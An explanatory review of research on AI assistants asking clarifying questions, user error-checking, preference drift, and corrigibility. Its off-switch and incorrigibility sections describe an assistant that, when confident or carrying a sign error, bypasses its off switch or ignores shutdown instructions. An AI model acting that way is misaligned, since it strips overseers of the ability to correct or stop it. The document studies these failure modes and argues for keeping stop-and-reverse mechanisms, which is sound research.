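A rule that maximises average benefit can leave unusual users with poor results. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this with a simple model of a tool that generates images, emails or travel plans. Each user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each preference departs from the group's taste with probability $p$. The tool asks about $k$ preferences and guesses the rest. If it guesses $B$ of them wrong, the user's utility is

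$$U = n - k - B,$$

so a question costs as much as a wrong guess.

With ten preferences, equal groups and $p = 0.1$, guessing every preference gives an average utility of 5. Asking one question raises this to 7.4, because the answer usually reveals the user's group, but further questions lower it. If $p$ is 0.4, one answer is such weak evidence about the other preferences that asking nothing is best.

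The result changes if 90% of users belong to one group. The table uses $p = 0.1$ again.

| What the tool does | Utility for the 90% | Utility for the 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Asks everyone two questions | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Asks a second question only after an unusual first answer | 7.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

Asking no questions is best on average, but it gives users in the smaller group almost nothing they want. An adaptive rule helps them just as much as asking everyone two questions, and it takes less of other people's time. Park and colleagues analyse only fixed numbers of questions, so they probably overestimate the burden of serving unusual users.

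They also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to test how concern for inequality affects the best number of questions. When each question lowered a user's utility by 0.3 times the value of a correct guess, asking four questions gave the highest average utility. With a strong aversion to inequality, it was best to ask about nine or all ten kinds. In the theoretical model, though, the best number can rise and then fall to zero as concern for inequality grows, because questions also lower the utility of the worst-off users.

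### People check less after answering questions

If an assistant relies on corrections, people have to notice its mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how clarifying questions affect whether people notice them, in an online experiment with 180 participants. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant responded, and the other half received a response straight away.

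Each decision had three parts, each with a stated requirement and an open preference. For example, a smart lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves. One of the three responses met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. All three matched the preferences participants had given, so the experiment tested whether people noticed broken requirements, not how they reacted when the assistant ignored their answers.

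| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct responses unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty responses unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Asked for changes because of a preference | 19% | 11% |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Participants who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and asked for fewer changes to suit their preferences. But they also accepted more mistakes, although their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher.

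Participants who had answered questions accepted a faulty response unchanged more often when the mistake was in a part they had been asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). They also named the broken requirement less often (23% compared with 37%).

Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the decision feel settled. Another explanation is that participants looked more closely at the other parts because those followed a randomly selected option, while the parts they had answered questions about matched their own choice. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Participants might also have checked the plans more carefully if they'd had to live with them.

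These results weaken the case for acting first. In the email example, acting first was worth 0.925 because the user corrected every wrong draft. Participants who had answered no questions named the planted mistake in only 38% of faulty responses. If users corrected wrong drafts at that rate, and an uncorrected one was worth nothing, acting first would be worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.38 \times 0.85 = 0.66$, below the 0.9 from asking. A wrong tone may be easier to spot than a late delivery date, but an assistant still needs to estimate how often people catch its mistakes.

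An assistant still needs to check its plan after asking a question. If it has just asked about installation, for example, it should compare the plan with the one-week deadline itself, because the user is now less likely to do so.

### Why a certain assistant has less reason to defer

An assistant that maximises expected utility has less reason to defer to a person's corrections as it becomes more certain about the person's utility. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The action has utility $U$ for the person, and switching off has utility 0.

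A person who knows $U$ and never errs allows good actions and stops bad ones, so waiting is worth $E[\max\{U, 0\}]$. The robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = E[\max\{U, 0\}] - \max\{E[U],\, 0\}.$$

The question "May I go ahead?" has zero value of information if the robot is certain whether the action is good.

In the table, a good action is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −2. The last column assumes the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

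| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acts at once | Waits for a person who never errs | Waits for a person who sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

At 80%, the robot should wait for either person. At 99%, waiting for the fallible person looks worse than acting, so the robot has a reason to bypass the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this can be right, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people have limited rationality, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

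A robot's actions are worth most to a person when its uncertainty about what the person wants matches the evidence. If designers made it as uncertain as possible, it would defer more but be less useful.

The answers that let an assistant stop asking therefore also give it less reason to accept correction. This does little harm if the assistant has learned the person's preferences accurately, but there is dispute about what happens if it hasn't.

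### Certain and wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which the argument for deference fails because of a programming error. An action is worth 2 to the person if an unknown number $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One assistant in ten has a sign error and calculates 54 instead of −50. For that assistant, both possible values of the action, 2 and 54, are higher than the value of the safe alternative, so it prefers the action whatever the person says and ignores an instruction to shut down.

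The faulty assistant is uncertain about $\theta$, but it cannot discover the sign error by learning about $\theta$. If both values of $\theta$ are equally likely, 5% of cases end in a loss of 50. An elicitation scheme can fail in the same way, as the thermostat scheme did when it wrongly assumed truthful answers.

A related objection is that once an assistant has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them, because a protest gives it no new information. If its model is wrong, it may dismiss the protest as a mistake. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response to Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, which favours assistance games.

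Defenders of assistance games reply that an assistant with the right prior and response model would eventually learn what people want and then need no correction. They are right, but getting the prior and the response model right is difficult. Behaviour alone can't show whether they are right, because a choice that looks like a mistake under one model can look like a preference under another. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that nobody can infer both a person's rewards and their rationality from behaviour without further assumptions. For the same reason, it was impossible to tell a careless thermostat user from an indifferent one.

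Another reply is to give the assistant a broader model. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out features the person cares about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant ones. Including too many features is therefore safer than including too few. But a broader model helps only if its designers think to include the right features, and Carey argues that reasoning over everything that might matter is computationally intractable.

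Designers can also make the assistant obey a shutdown instruction regardless of its own estimates. In Carey's example, this lets the person achieve an average gain of 0.9 instead of a loss. But the protection fails if the assistant can avoid situations in which the instruction works. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued for training deference directly. According to *The Veto Variable*, rewarding an assistant for deferring and penalising it for trying to avoid shutdown could plausibly make deference a stable trait.

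The most practical approach is to decide separately when to stop asking questions and when to stop accepting corrections. Questions take the person's time even when the assistant is right, so the assistant has good reason to stop asking once it is confident. Leaving a way to stop or reverse an action takes very little effort until someone uses it, and it protects against errors that the assistant can't detect from its own confidence.

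### When to start asking again

Even an accurate estimate can go out of date. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that someone wants the room at 21 degrees, and there is a 3% chance each month that this changes. After a year with no new evidence, it should be only 69% sure. If a wrong setting reduces utility by 0.4 and asking a question reduces it by 0.05, the assistant should ask again once the chance of being wrong exceeds 12.5%, which happens after just over four months.

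An assistant needs to recheck some preferences sooner than others. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant whose long-term memory separates stable values, preferences tied to a particular setting, and goals for the current session. The assistant's confidence in each fades at a different rate unless new evidence supports it. Judging by the base rates alone, confidence halves after about 69 days for a stable value, seven days for a preference tied to a setting, and one and a half days for a session goal.

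New evidence can also contradict an old preference. Someone who usually likes detailed explanations might ask for a short one because their job has changed, because they are in a meeting, or because they are being sarcastic about the last answer. CAPTURE can keep the old preference, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, wait for more evidence, or ask. It asks when the spread of its probabilities over these six actions passes a threshold, which Hossain and colleagues set to allow at most one question per twelve interactions. This query budget replaces a penalty for each question.

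They also derive a condition based on cost. Suppose that treating a remark wrongly costs 1, the assistant would do so with probability $e$ if it didn't ask, the person's answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, and the question costs $\kappa$. Asking is worthwhile if

$$\kappa + \varepsilon < e.$$

If the assistant would be wrong 20% of the time without asking, and 5% of answers are misleading, asking lowers its error rate by 15 percentage points. The question is worth asking as long as the burden of asking is less than 0.15 times the harm of a wrong action.

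On 480 simulated histories, CAPTURE adopted 83.5% of genuine changes and wrongly stored 8.9% of jokes, typing errors and other weak evidence. A memory that favoured the most recent statement adopted slightly more genuine changes, 85.7%, but also stored 41.2% of the weak evidence.

An assistant shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as proof that nothing has changed. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered questions accepted about half of the faulty responses without asking for changes. An explicit correction is much stronger evidence, and a good reason to ask again even if the assistant was confident before.
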